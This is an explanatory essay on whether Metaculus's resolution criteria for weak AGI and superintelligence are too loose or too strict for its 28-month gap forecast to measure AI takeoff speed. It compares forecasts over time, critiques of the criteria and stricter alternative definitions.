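# Are Metaculus's weak-AGI and superintelligence criteria too loose to forecast takeoff speed?

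## What the question asks, how it would be settled and what forecasters have said

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users assign probabilities to future events, and the site combines their answers into a single forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Several of its longest-running questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can handle the same broad range of intellectual tasks as a person. One of them, question 9062 (the "gap question"), is about how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late July 2026, the median forecast was 28.1 months.

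Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. The 28-month figure is a forecast of takeoff speed only if the events at either end of that period mark those two levels of ability. Metaculus defines both events in its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a forecasting question resolves.

### Takeoff speed as a number of months

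The idea of a takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that coding assistants already save programmers at AI companies a little time. He supposes that such a tool does 1% of the work of building the next AI, and that a later one might do 5% or 50%. An AGI could, by definition, do all of it, working much faster than people and in millions of copies. The open question is how sharply progress would speed up from then on.

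Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much warning people get. Alexander had discussed this in a 2022 essay, excerpted in *Superintelligence*, an archive page for the blog. In a slow takeoff, governments and researchers can see the change coming and test AIs slightly below human level before anything stronger exists. In a fast one, they have to finish the safety work beforehand, with no trial and error. The essay follows a long argument between two researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which GDP doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Yudkowsky expects something closer to a jump and doubts that GDP would show it in time, since regulators could, for instance, keep self-driving cars off the roads until a far more capable system arrived.

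Metaculus and others measure takeoff speed by the number of months AI takes to get from a lower level of ability to a higher one, which avoids the trouble with GDP. The prediction market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur*, on Manifold, counts a takeoff as fast if superintelligence arrives within six months of the first AGI and there is major social, political or environmental disruption in the same six months. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson usually counts from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them.

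Davidson's estimates also depend heavily on the starting point chosen for takeoff. Counting from 20% to 100% of AI research and development, instead of the whole economy's cognitive work, gave a slower takeoff, with roughly a 10% chance of less than one year, 30% of less than three and 70% of less than ten. Davidson's separate best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence, nominally the subject of the gap question, was under a year, absent a deliberate slowdown.

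The time between two AI milestones depends on how far apart they are as well as on how fast AI is improving. Alexander's 2022 essay gives a toy example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody gets a paper into a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the rate of improvement is the same. At that rate, getting from level *a* to level *b* takes log(*b*/*a*) ÷ log 3 years, so reaching an IQ of 200 takes about one year from 66 and about two years from 22. Inferring the rate of improvement from a gap in months therefore requires knowing the distance between the milestones.

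### The starting event: four tests and a rule against cobbling

The gap question borrows its starting event from an older one, question 3479 (the weak-AGI question). Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put that question to Metaculus users on 18 January 2020. A copy of the full criteria, as they stood in March 2023, survives as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A system has to meet four conditions, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

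- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, and the silver, which nobody ever won, was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation.
- It scores 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset, or on a comparable set where humans score at least 90%. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to pin down. If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
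- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam, the American college admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system works from images of the exam pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are fair game in training so long as they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
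- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls alone, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

A "single unified software system" must pass all four tests. Its parts must be integrated enough that it could, for example, explain how it solved an SAT question, or describe its progress in a game and identify objects on the screen while it plays. According to the criteria, this requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs, one per test, presented as a single system, rather than to test introspection.

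The question ordinarily resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that can meet all the criteria, or when developers state confidently and credibly that their existing system can. A company could therefore settle the question without publishing a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the first on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules months later.

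An earlier version of the text used the phrase "an artificial general intelligence" for whatever met the criteria. The later version uses "AI system", and the title uses "weakly general". These differences probably explain why the gap question's title has "weak" in brackets, in the phrase "a (weak) AGI".

In late July 2026 the weak-AGI question was still open. Metaculus gave a median date of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. A stored copy of the page from 26 October 2026 also lists the question as open, but its figures are all unchanged since July and may be out of date. In November 2024 the median was 2 October 2027, so the expected date of the starting event moved only about a month earlier in nearly two years. It varied in between, and a copy from June 2026 shows a Metaculus median as late as June 2028.

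### The end event: any human task, at a week's notice

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, opened the gap question on 30 December 2021 (casens is a Metaculus username). The wording of its end event is on record thanks to Vasco Grilo, who quoted it while offering a $10,000 bet that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2028. In the comments under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo confirms that the definition comes from the Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI.

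Metaculus has a very similar question about a superintelligent "oracle", but the dates strongly suggest that the definition comes from the gap question. The definition bases its threshold on what humans could do in 2021 and mentions that year's Nobel prizes. The gap question opened two days before the end of 2021, well after the oracle question opened in May 2020.

By that definition, a superintelligent AI can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 as well as the best humans in each field, or better. The examples run well beyond desk work:

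- competing in the top ranks of professional e-sports and of physical sports
- preparing and serving food
- giving emotional and psychotherapeutic support
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a 2021 Nobel prize
- creating original art and entertainment
- designing software and AI at a professional level

The AI may design specialist sub-agents instead of doing everything itself. For example, one robot could beat professional footballers but be useless at brain surgery, while another could perform the surgery but be useless at football.

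The definition allows for the possibility that nobody can say exactly when an AI first meets it. An AI counts if it already has the capacity to do any given task, or can learn or invent that capacity within seven days. During that week it has internet access, and computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. It is unclear how much hardware this includes. For example, an AI that could design a champion football robot in a week but would need a year to get one built might or might not count.

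Compared with the usual idea of a takeoff, the definition covers a very broad range of skills but does not require an especially high level in each. A single human skill that the AI cannot pick up in a week is enough to fail it. However, an AI that only matches the best human in every field would satisfy it, whereas "far beyond human level" suggests something more.

The resolution procedure is much vaguer than the one for weak AGI. The question resolves according to "widespread media and historical consensus", with no panel or set of benchmarks. One of Grilo's critics quoted that phrase as evidence that full automation was not required, and Grilo replied by quoting the definition. Both are right about the text, which sets a demanding bar but leaves journalists and historians to decide whether an AI has cleared it. The question closes to forecasts in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

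A commenter under Grilo's post pointed out that the gap question relies on the weak-AGI question's definition for its starting event, which is also the natural reading of the gap question's title. *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the site's AGI questions but leaves open which definition of weak AGI the gap question uses. Neither discussion mentions any edit to the gap question's wording since it opened.

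### How Metaculus turns forecasts into one number

On a question like this, each forecaster draws a probability curve over a range of durations in months. Metaculus keeps each person's latest curve, gives more weight to the more recent ones, and averages them into a single curve, the community prediction. The median is the point on that curve with half the probability on each side. The middle-50% range runs from the lower quartile to the upper one.

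That range therefore reflects both how unsure individual forecasters are and how much they disagree with one another. A wide range could mean that every forecaster is very unsure, or that some expect months and others expect decades, and the published quartiles do not distinguish between these cases.

Numeric questions on Metaculus have a set range and can use a linear or logarithmic scale, according to *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, a review of how earlier AI questions on the site turned out. For the gap question, the range runs from 0.033 months (one day) to 600 months (50 years). Those limits only make much sense on a logarithmic scale, because on a linear one the whole first year would take up 2% of the width. Forecasters can also put probability below or above the range, as a single amount on each side.

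In July 2025 the lumps held 1.2% and 12.1%, according to Metaculus. The small one covers cases where the two events happen at almost the same time, for instance because the first system to meet all four conditions is already superintelligent. The large one covers gaps of more than half a century and presumably also includes forecasts that superintelligence will never come.

If 12.1% of the probability in the July 2025 forecast lies above 600 months, that part alone adds at least 72.6 months to the average gap (0.121 × 600). The average was therefore more than six years, while the median was two and a half. The exact average can't be calculated because the forecast doesn't specify how the probability is distributed above 600 months, which is a good reason for Metaculus to publish a median. But the median of "about 30 months" doesn't show people who plan around it how lopsided the distribution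 is.

### The forecasts since 2022

The table compares the gap question with the oracle question (number 4123). Durations are in months, with the middle-50% range in brackets where one is recorded.

| Date | Gap question | Forecasters | Oracle question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.47–119) | 231 |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (4.99–97.8) | 233 |
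| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.15–120) | 320 | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.46–135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.02–159) | 240 |
| March 2026 | 34.5 | 339 | 28.8 | – |
| July 2026 | 28.1 (8.45–117) | 357 | – | – |

The record of older forecasts is patchier. Alexander cited 41 months in 2022, according to the excerpts in *Superintelligence*. *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, the LessWrong comparison, gives 25.82 months, from when the median date for weak AGI was April 2026. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an undated discussion about career advice, mentions superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. The source of that figure is unclear, but it may well be the oracle question.

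Apart from the ten-month figure, the median has moved between roughly two and three and a half years, with no steady trend. The largest change in the table is the first, a twelve-month drop from 42.2 months on casens's question in November 2024 to the July 2025 reading. The median then rose slowly for eight months and fell again. These changes are small compared with the range of the forecast. In July 2026 it put a quarter of the probability below 8.45 months and a quarter above 117 months, nearly ten years, so the upper quartile was about fourteen times the lower one. By Manifold's six-month standard, this implies a little less than a one-in-four chance of a gap short enough for a fast takeoff, and at least as large a chance of one that most people would call slow.

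The gap question has also drawn a small crowd, with 357 forecasters over the four and a half years to July 2026, against about 1,800 for the weak-AGI question. Only 18 of those 357 joined between March and July 2026, when the median fell by more than six months, so a few newcomers or a few regulars revising their forecasts could account for a good part of the change.

The oracle question has moved in the opposite direction. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It should not need physical skills such as playing football or serving food, so it would be expected to arrive sooner than an AI that can do everything, and the medians are consistent with this. Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* had a median of 19.7 months in December 2024, when the gap question's median was more than 22 months higher. By March 2026 the difference was under six months.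 The oracle question has a lower upper limit, 360 months, and in December 2024 forecasters put 16.1% of the probability above that limit and 3.9% below one day. The difference between the medians may have shrunk because forecasters came to expect physical skills to follow intellectual ones sooner. It is equally possible that different people were answering the two questions, since the oracle question had only 240 forecasters in October 2025 and the gap question had 332.

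## The case that the criteria are too loose

The objection to reading the gap question as a takeoff forecast is that the criteria for both events are too loose. The starting event is a system passing four narrow tests, which it might do without much general ability, so the measured gap could begin with a system few people would call AGI. The end event has no tests, so two careful people could date it years apart.

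### Can a system pass all four tests without being general?

Greg Colbourn cited Metaculus's AGI forecasts in a post about the danger of superintelligence. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the forecasts were about bad indicators of AGI, and Colbourn defended the tests. The commenter argued that every condition except the Turing test is a narrow task, and that success at it gives no reason to expect success at anything else. Training a model for a few specific tasks is also much easier than building a general intelligence, so the first system to pass would probably not be an AGI, and an AI company might have built it for the publicity.

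Colbourn answered that the rule against cobbling prevents this, because a single system that passes four such different tests without special training for them must be general enough to do many other things. Scott Alexander had made much the same argument in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Alexander thought passing the tests would be easier than being fully human-level, but expected a system would still need "some kind of impressive general intelligence" to succeed in such different areas.

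The commenter pointed out that the rule doesn't mention special training. It excludes a bundle of separate programs, but a neural network is a single system however its developers trained it. Somebody could fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on chosen examples) on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One network would then do all three, and it could describe its reasoning in words, as the rule requires. It might even get worse at unrelated tasks. Colbourn accepted the point but added that nobody seemed to be doing this.

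Colbourn's reply answers the crudest version of the objection. The rule, in the copy kept by Our World in Data, requires "a single system applicable to many problems", and a network that could do only the four tests would fail it. The GPT-5 example satisfies the rule only because GPT-5 could already do many things before the fine-tuning. So a company that trained for the tests would probably start from a fairly general model.

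But passing the tests doesn't show how capable the system is at everything else. A comment in a forum thread with David Mathers notes that all the tasks are short. An AI could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers because it couldn't keep a long project going. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems in ten areas of ability, using adapted versions of psychological tests for humans, and gives GPT-4 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. Both models do well where knowledge matters most, but current systems have severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Of Metaculus's four tests, only the game requires a system to learn something new and retain it, and that learning is limited to one game.

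This matters for takeoff speed because the feedback loop depends on AI's ability to do AI research. Colbourn took the four tests together to imply human-level ability at nearly all work, including AI research. The commenter replied, correctly it seems, that none of the tests has anything to do with AI research. If the first system to pass is a poor researcher, the measured interval will include the time AI takes to become a good one, which comes before the takeoff.

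Some people would call such a system AGI. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there, including Leon Bergen and David Danks, concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. But the objection depends only on the claim that passing the tests doesn't establish human-level ability in all areas.

### When has an AI learned to do "any task"?

The argument about the end event is a reconstruction from the question's wording, not a particular critic's argument. Because no number of successes proves that an AI can do every task, whoever dates the event has to decide when to stop looking for a failure, and a single one would rule the AI out.

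That would matter little if AI improved evenly, because it would master the last few tasks soon after the rest. With abilities as uneven as those in *A Definition of AGI*, the last few could take years longer. Suppose that in 2030 an AI outperforms the best humans at everything anyone has tried, but nobody has compared it with the best psychotherapists over a full course of treatment. A trial does so in 2033, and the AI wins. Two judges who have read the question carefully could still date superintelligence differently. One says 2030, because the AI very probably had the ability by then. The other says 2033, because until then one of the question's own examples was unproven. If the AI had lost that trial and won a second one in 2035, the first judge would have been wrong by up to five years.

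Metaculus users already disagree about the wording of a much narrower question. It concerns an AI that can build a programming system that can, in turn, write speech-recognition software "from scratch". According to the commenter who argued with Colbourn, some users think existing AI meets this condition, since a coding model can write a standard training script and run it on public data. Others seem to think "from scratch" requires a new design. "Any task" covers far more than one piece of software, so it leaves room for much larger disagreements.

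The gap question can still resolve, since journalists and historians may well settle on a date. But they might choose the launch of a famous product, which could come well before or after an AI first met the definition.

### How much a one-year error matters

Suppose that AI reaches roughly human-level ability in January 2028 and goes far beyond it by January 2030, so the true takeoff lasts 24 months. The table gives the interval that Metaculus would record if the official date of either event were a year early, correct or a year late.

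| | Superintelligence dated January 2029 | Superintelligence dated January 2030 | Superintelligence dated January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AGI dated January 2027** | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |
| **Weak AGI dated January 2028** | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| **Weak AGI dated January 2029** | 0 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The same takeoff can produce any result from zero to four years. In general:

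measured interval = true interval + error in the end date − error in the start date

where an error is positive if the official date is too late. Errors in the same direction cancel out, as they do in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and errors in opposite directions add up. A starting event dated too early lengthens the interval, and one dated too late shortens it.

A one-year error is more than 40% of the July 2026 median, and it matters most when takeoff is fast. If the true interval were six months, a starting date one year too early would make the measured interval 18 months, which is not fast by Manifold's six-month standard. A starting date one year too late would put weak AGI six months after superintelligence.

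### Some of the conditions are too strict

Some of the conditions for weak AGI are oddly strict or hard to check. By 2026 this was a more visible problem than looseness, which would make the official date of weak AGI come too early. In February, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

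These are three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass every test. This is probably a minor problem, because newer models tend to keep the abilities of older ones. The detailed requirements of the individual tests are a bigger problem.

The weak-AGI question ties its Turing test to the Loebner Silver Prize, which no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes how the finals worked up to 2018. There were four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds, and in each round a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one chatbot and one human. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The post rates this as the hardest of the question's four tests because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on a weak point.

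The Loebner Prize contest ran once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a separate question that drew five forecasters, resolved as "ambiguous" on 14 March 2025, presumably because there was no longer a prize to win. The weak-AGI question doesn't depend on the prize still existing, since it only requires a test "of the type" that would have won silver, but somebody has to decide which tests are of that type.

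The best candidate appeared two weeks later, on 31 March 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego published a study in which participants talked to a person and an AI and then chose which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about 23% of the time.

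A rate of 73% would be enough for silver under Loebner conditions, but Global CIO's *GPT-4.5 Passes Three-Way Turing Test* reports that these conversations lasted only five minutes. Those in the Loebner finals lasted 25, and the judges were experts. The study shows that a 2025 model could pass a fairly demanding Turing test, but not whether GPT-4.5 could "reliably" pass one of the Loebner type, so Mollick's count is generous here.

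An expert judge may not even need 25 minutes. The comment in Mathers's thread repeats a suggestion from the Metaculus discussion that the judge ask how to make chemical weapons. A mainstream chatbot, however intelligent, will give itself away by responding with a stiff lecture. Another participant in the thread agreed that this was an easy way for a judge to win. A chatbot can also give itself away by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, observed that an exact figure for the population of Norway doesn't sound very human.

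A company could probably train both habits out of a model, but few customers want a chatbot that pretends to be ignorant. The question resolves only when a system that can pass exists, so this part of the test depends on what companies choose to build as well as on what AI can do. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued in *Science* that the Turing test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence, as eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* reports.

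**The Winograd test and the SAT.** Mollick's claims about these two tests are easier to believe, though they don't quite match the question's requirements. Blockchain.News gives no GPT-3 score to compare with the 90% required on the Winograd test. It also gives the SAT threshold as 75%, but the actual threshold is the 75th percentile of students, which GPT-4 scored well above.

The problem with the SAT criterion is its limit of fewer than ten exams in the training data, which is presumably meant to stop a system from memorising the answers. Companies now train their models on much of the public internet, which contains many old SAT papers. One participant in Mathers's thread thought it very unlikely that current frontier models meet the limit, and doubted that companies would want to disclose their training data. A model could therefore get full marks on a new exam and still be ineligible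 because its training data included too many old ones.

*Montezuma's Revenge* has been the hardest of the four requirements to meet. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against a pass because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. General-purpose models have only recently become able to finish old video games. Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 in about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

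In September the investor Joey Krug showed GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, playing *Montezuma's Revenge* through level 3, with pauses to reason. Krug doubted that this met the fine print. The question's text offers at least three grounds for doubt:

- The limit is the equivalent of 100 hours of "real-time play". If the clock stops whenever the model reasons, the limit says nothing about how long it spends thinking.
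- The system has to explore all 24 rooms, which is a different measure from the number of levels it finishes.
- The system has to *learn* the game within the limit. A language model may have read walkthroughs in training, and the text doesn't say whether that counts. The commenter who argued with Colbourn noticed a similar gap, since a developer could train a system on very similar games first.

Another test of the same model shows how much such details matter. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI copes with interactive environments that are new to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a score of 99% with a different harness. A panel ruling on the Atari test would have to decide which aids to allow, with little guidance from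 the criteria.

### Has OpenAI already settled the question?

The weak-AGI question can resolve based on the developers' statements alone, so a public announcement could matter more than any of these tests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

Brockman's remark shouldn't count under the rules, because it doesn't refer to the four conditions. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads it as a claim that people may one day look back on this moment as the start of an era, and notes that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Marcus disputed even the broader claim and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

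A more specific announcement could settle the question, though. OpenAI knows how many SAT exams are in its training data and could run the game in whatever way it considered fair. If it then said that GPT-6 Astra met all four conditions, the question could resolve within days, unless somebody disputed the claim and sent it to the panel. The date of the starting event therefore depends partly on whether a company makes such a statement.

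### Is the official start likely to be early or late?

The strict clauses push the date of weak AGI later, while the narrowness of the tests pushes it earlier. The first effect could be large. A commenter on the post *On the Loebner Silver Prize* suggests that AI might fully automate AI software research before it could win the silver medal, and the post's author replied that this was possible in the longer run. In that case the feedback loop would already be running when the weak-AGI criteria were met, and the gap question would miss the first part of the takeoff.

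Forecasts for weak AGI have shifted in a way that fits this worry. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert saying Metaculus users now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out. The shift more likely came from forecasters looking harder at the remaining conditions, especially the game, than from ChatGPT and its successors convincing them that AI was progressing more slowly. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent, treats the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, with the game keeping it open. On that view, if the July 2026 median of September 2027 is right, the official start will be about seven years late.

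Whether the official start is early or late depends on what people mean by human-level AI. If they mean a full score in *A Definition of AGI*, a system that passes the four tests may still fall well short, in which case the measured interval will be too long. The interval will be too short for people who count takeoff from the point where AI does most AI research, if that happens before any system passes the Atari test, as it may.

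## The case for using the forecast, and the stricter alternatives

A defender of the forecast can accept that Metaculus's criteria have most of these faults. But anyone can read the criteria and work out which way they are likely to err. If the errors mostly run in one direction, people can still learn something about takeoff from the 28-month median.

### Why written criteria help

Small changes to the definition of "AGI" can move forecasts of its arrival by decades. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Someone who forecasts "AGI" without defining it could mean either. The group has mostly dropped the term in favour of narrower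 milestones.

Written criteria also let people check forecasts afterwards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Nobody could have made that comparison if the forecasts had been about "AGI" in general. This helps the gap question less than the weak-AGI question, because nobody can score the gap until both events have happened and the media have agreed on a date for the end event.

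Forecasters may also allow for odd wording. When somebody on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted how many forecasters had read the fine print, a commenter replied that they suspected most Metaculus users are used to noticing how a question departs from its intent. If the commenter is right, the 28.1-month forecast already reflects the Atari game and the defunct Loebner Prize, which makes it a better forecast of the official interval but not a forecast of takeoff. A forecaster who expects the official start to come two years late should give a shorter answer, whatever they think about takeoff.

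### The bounding argument

The best defence treats the official interval as an upper limit on the length of the takeoff:

1. Metaculus's weak AGI arrives no later than AI with roughly human-level general ability.
2. Metaculus's superintelligence arrives no earlier than AI far beyond human level.
3. The official interval therefore begins no later than the takeoff and ends no earlier.
4. So the takeoff can't last longer than the official interval.

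If both premises are certain, the July 2026 forecast implies at least a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than 28.1 months, and at least a 25% chance of one shorter than 8.45 months. The upper quartile of 117 months does not similarly imply a 25% chance of a takeoff longer than that, because an official interval of ten years could contain a slow takeoff or a fast one that began long after some system passed the four tests. The argument can therefore support a forecast of fast takeoff but not of slow takeoff.

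The conclusion weakens quickly if the premises are uncertain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both hold. In the worst case, the official interval is short in every future where at least one fails. The minimum chance of a takeoff under 28.1 months then falls from 50% to 30%, and the minimum chance of one under 8.45 months falls from 25% to 5%. Something like this worst case is plausible, because a late official start both violates the first premise and shortens the official interval.

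The first premise is the weaker of the two, because the strict clauses could delay the official start until after AI has begun to automate AI research. Recent forecasts make this more likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The July median for weak AGI was September 2027, so either could easily arrive first.

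The second premise is better supported, because the definition of superintelligence comes close to full automation, as Vasco Grilo argued. Physical skills such as football and cooking could delay the official date until long after AI has surpassed humans at intellectual work. But the premise fails if robotics advances quickly, because an AI could then meet the definition by matching the best humans without far surpassing them. It also fails if journalists and historians settle on a date too early.

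The argument is therefore most useful to people who measure takeoff from the point where AI can do nearly everything a person can, and much less useful to those who measure it from the automation of AI research.

### Stricter tests for AGI

An obvious repair is to make the starting event harder. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the oracle question, also wrote the strong-AGI question, number 5121. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026. A single unified system again has to meet four conditions, but they only need to be within the reach of "at least some humans", not a typical college-educated person:

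- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and try to unmask the machine.
- It can follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, once it has a suitable robotic body.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of questions covering many academic and professional subjects.
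- It solves programming problems from a benchmark called APPS, with only its first answer counting.

The stricter version removes several of the weak version's problems. Its Turing test no longer depends on a defunct contest, and one well-designed demonstration is enough. The model car task tests physical skills, which the definition of superintelligence also includes. However, Metaculus's administrators still have to judge whether the Turing test was well designed, and two of the other conditions are question-and-answer benchmarks that provide little evidence of whether a system can manage a long project.

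A harder starting event would also make the bounding argument less reliable. Suppose AI automates its own research in 2028 but can't assemble the car until 2031. An interval that starts in 2031 misses the first three years of the takeoff. The weak version is more likely to start the interval too early, and the strong version is more likely to start it too late.

Some people think that even the strong version is too weak. One Manifold user, who created the small prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worried that a rigid model might qualify even if it could not create truly new capabilities for itself. In April 2026 the market put the chance of a yes at 76%, though traders had staked very little play money on it.

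When the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator will decide whether it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI. The suggested standard is whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or whether it only lacks scale and resources. This standard is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but the result depends on one person's opinion, perhaps with help from a few AI safety researchers.

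Barnett has since proposed another definition, which he considers clearer and more thorough. It requires an AI to pass a single Turing test lasting at least two consecutive hours. The judges and human participants must all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails, and must all be trying to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, an AI would pass if half the judges wrongly picked one of them as the machine.

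This definition specifies who the judges should be and what counts as a pass, both of which the weak version leaves vague, but it drops the model car and any direct test of physical skill. An intelligent AI can still fail by being too knowledgeable or too polite, which expert judges would be especially good at spotting. The question resolves when somebody publishes a successful result, so the date depends partly on when somebody organises such a test.

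### Asking people whether AGI has arrived

Another Manifold market relies on a monthly vote by Manifold users on whether weak AGI exists, rather than on tests. Its creator wanted a community consensus, complaining that other markets use arbitrary criteria chosen by one person. The poll doesn't define AGI, except that a weak system need not manipulate the physical world. A second poll, due to begin in September 2024, covers superintelligence.

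The six-month period starts in the first month when more people answer yes than no to the AGI poll. The market resolves yes if superintelligence gets its own majority within that period, or if it gets a majority before AGI does, which the creator calls a contradiction. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025.

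The polls avoid the SAT and Atari problems, and they can reflect abilities that nobody thought to test in 2020. But the market measures how quickly opinion changes, and opinion can change while AI stays the same. Different people might vote one month, or a popular product might win over a few doubters. People may also raise their standards as AI improves. If they raised them more for superintelligence than for AGI, the market would record a long interval even during a fast takeoff.

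### Measuring takeoff by the work AI can do

Some forecasters define the two events in terms of work instead of exams and polls. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives separate forecasts for two kinds of superintelligence.

The lower threshold requires AI to be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different AIs can cover different fields. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this happens within one year of AGI, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. The main argument for a short gap is that AI has often gone from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. But there is less training data at the top of the human range, and an AI that beats experts in a contest may still make mistakes that no genius would.

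The higher one must be able to advance technology by a century in one year if it controls its own laboratories and factories. Here the corresponding figures are two, ten and fifty years. Alexander argues that the gap is longer because inventors usually need widespread experience with one generation of technology before they can develop the next. If that experience takes more than a year to build up, even a brilliant AI can't fit a century of progress into a year.

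Alexander's 90% thresholds avoid the problem of the last few tasks, since an AI can fail at some things and still qualify. But nobody has said which jobs or fields count, or who decides.

The AI Futures Project's milestones follow the feedback loop more closely. They begin with an "automated coder", which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Next come the superhuman AI researcher and then "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. If the median professional had a skill rating of 1,000 and the best human 1,400, the AI would need 2,200. Unlike Metaculus's definition, this one sets a level "far beyond human", but it leaves out physical work and requires a skill scale that extends well past human ability.

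In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance that it would take more than about ten. He warned against estimating these intervals by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but the median time between them was only about 1.25 years, because both dates have long tails.

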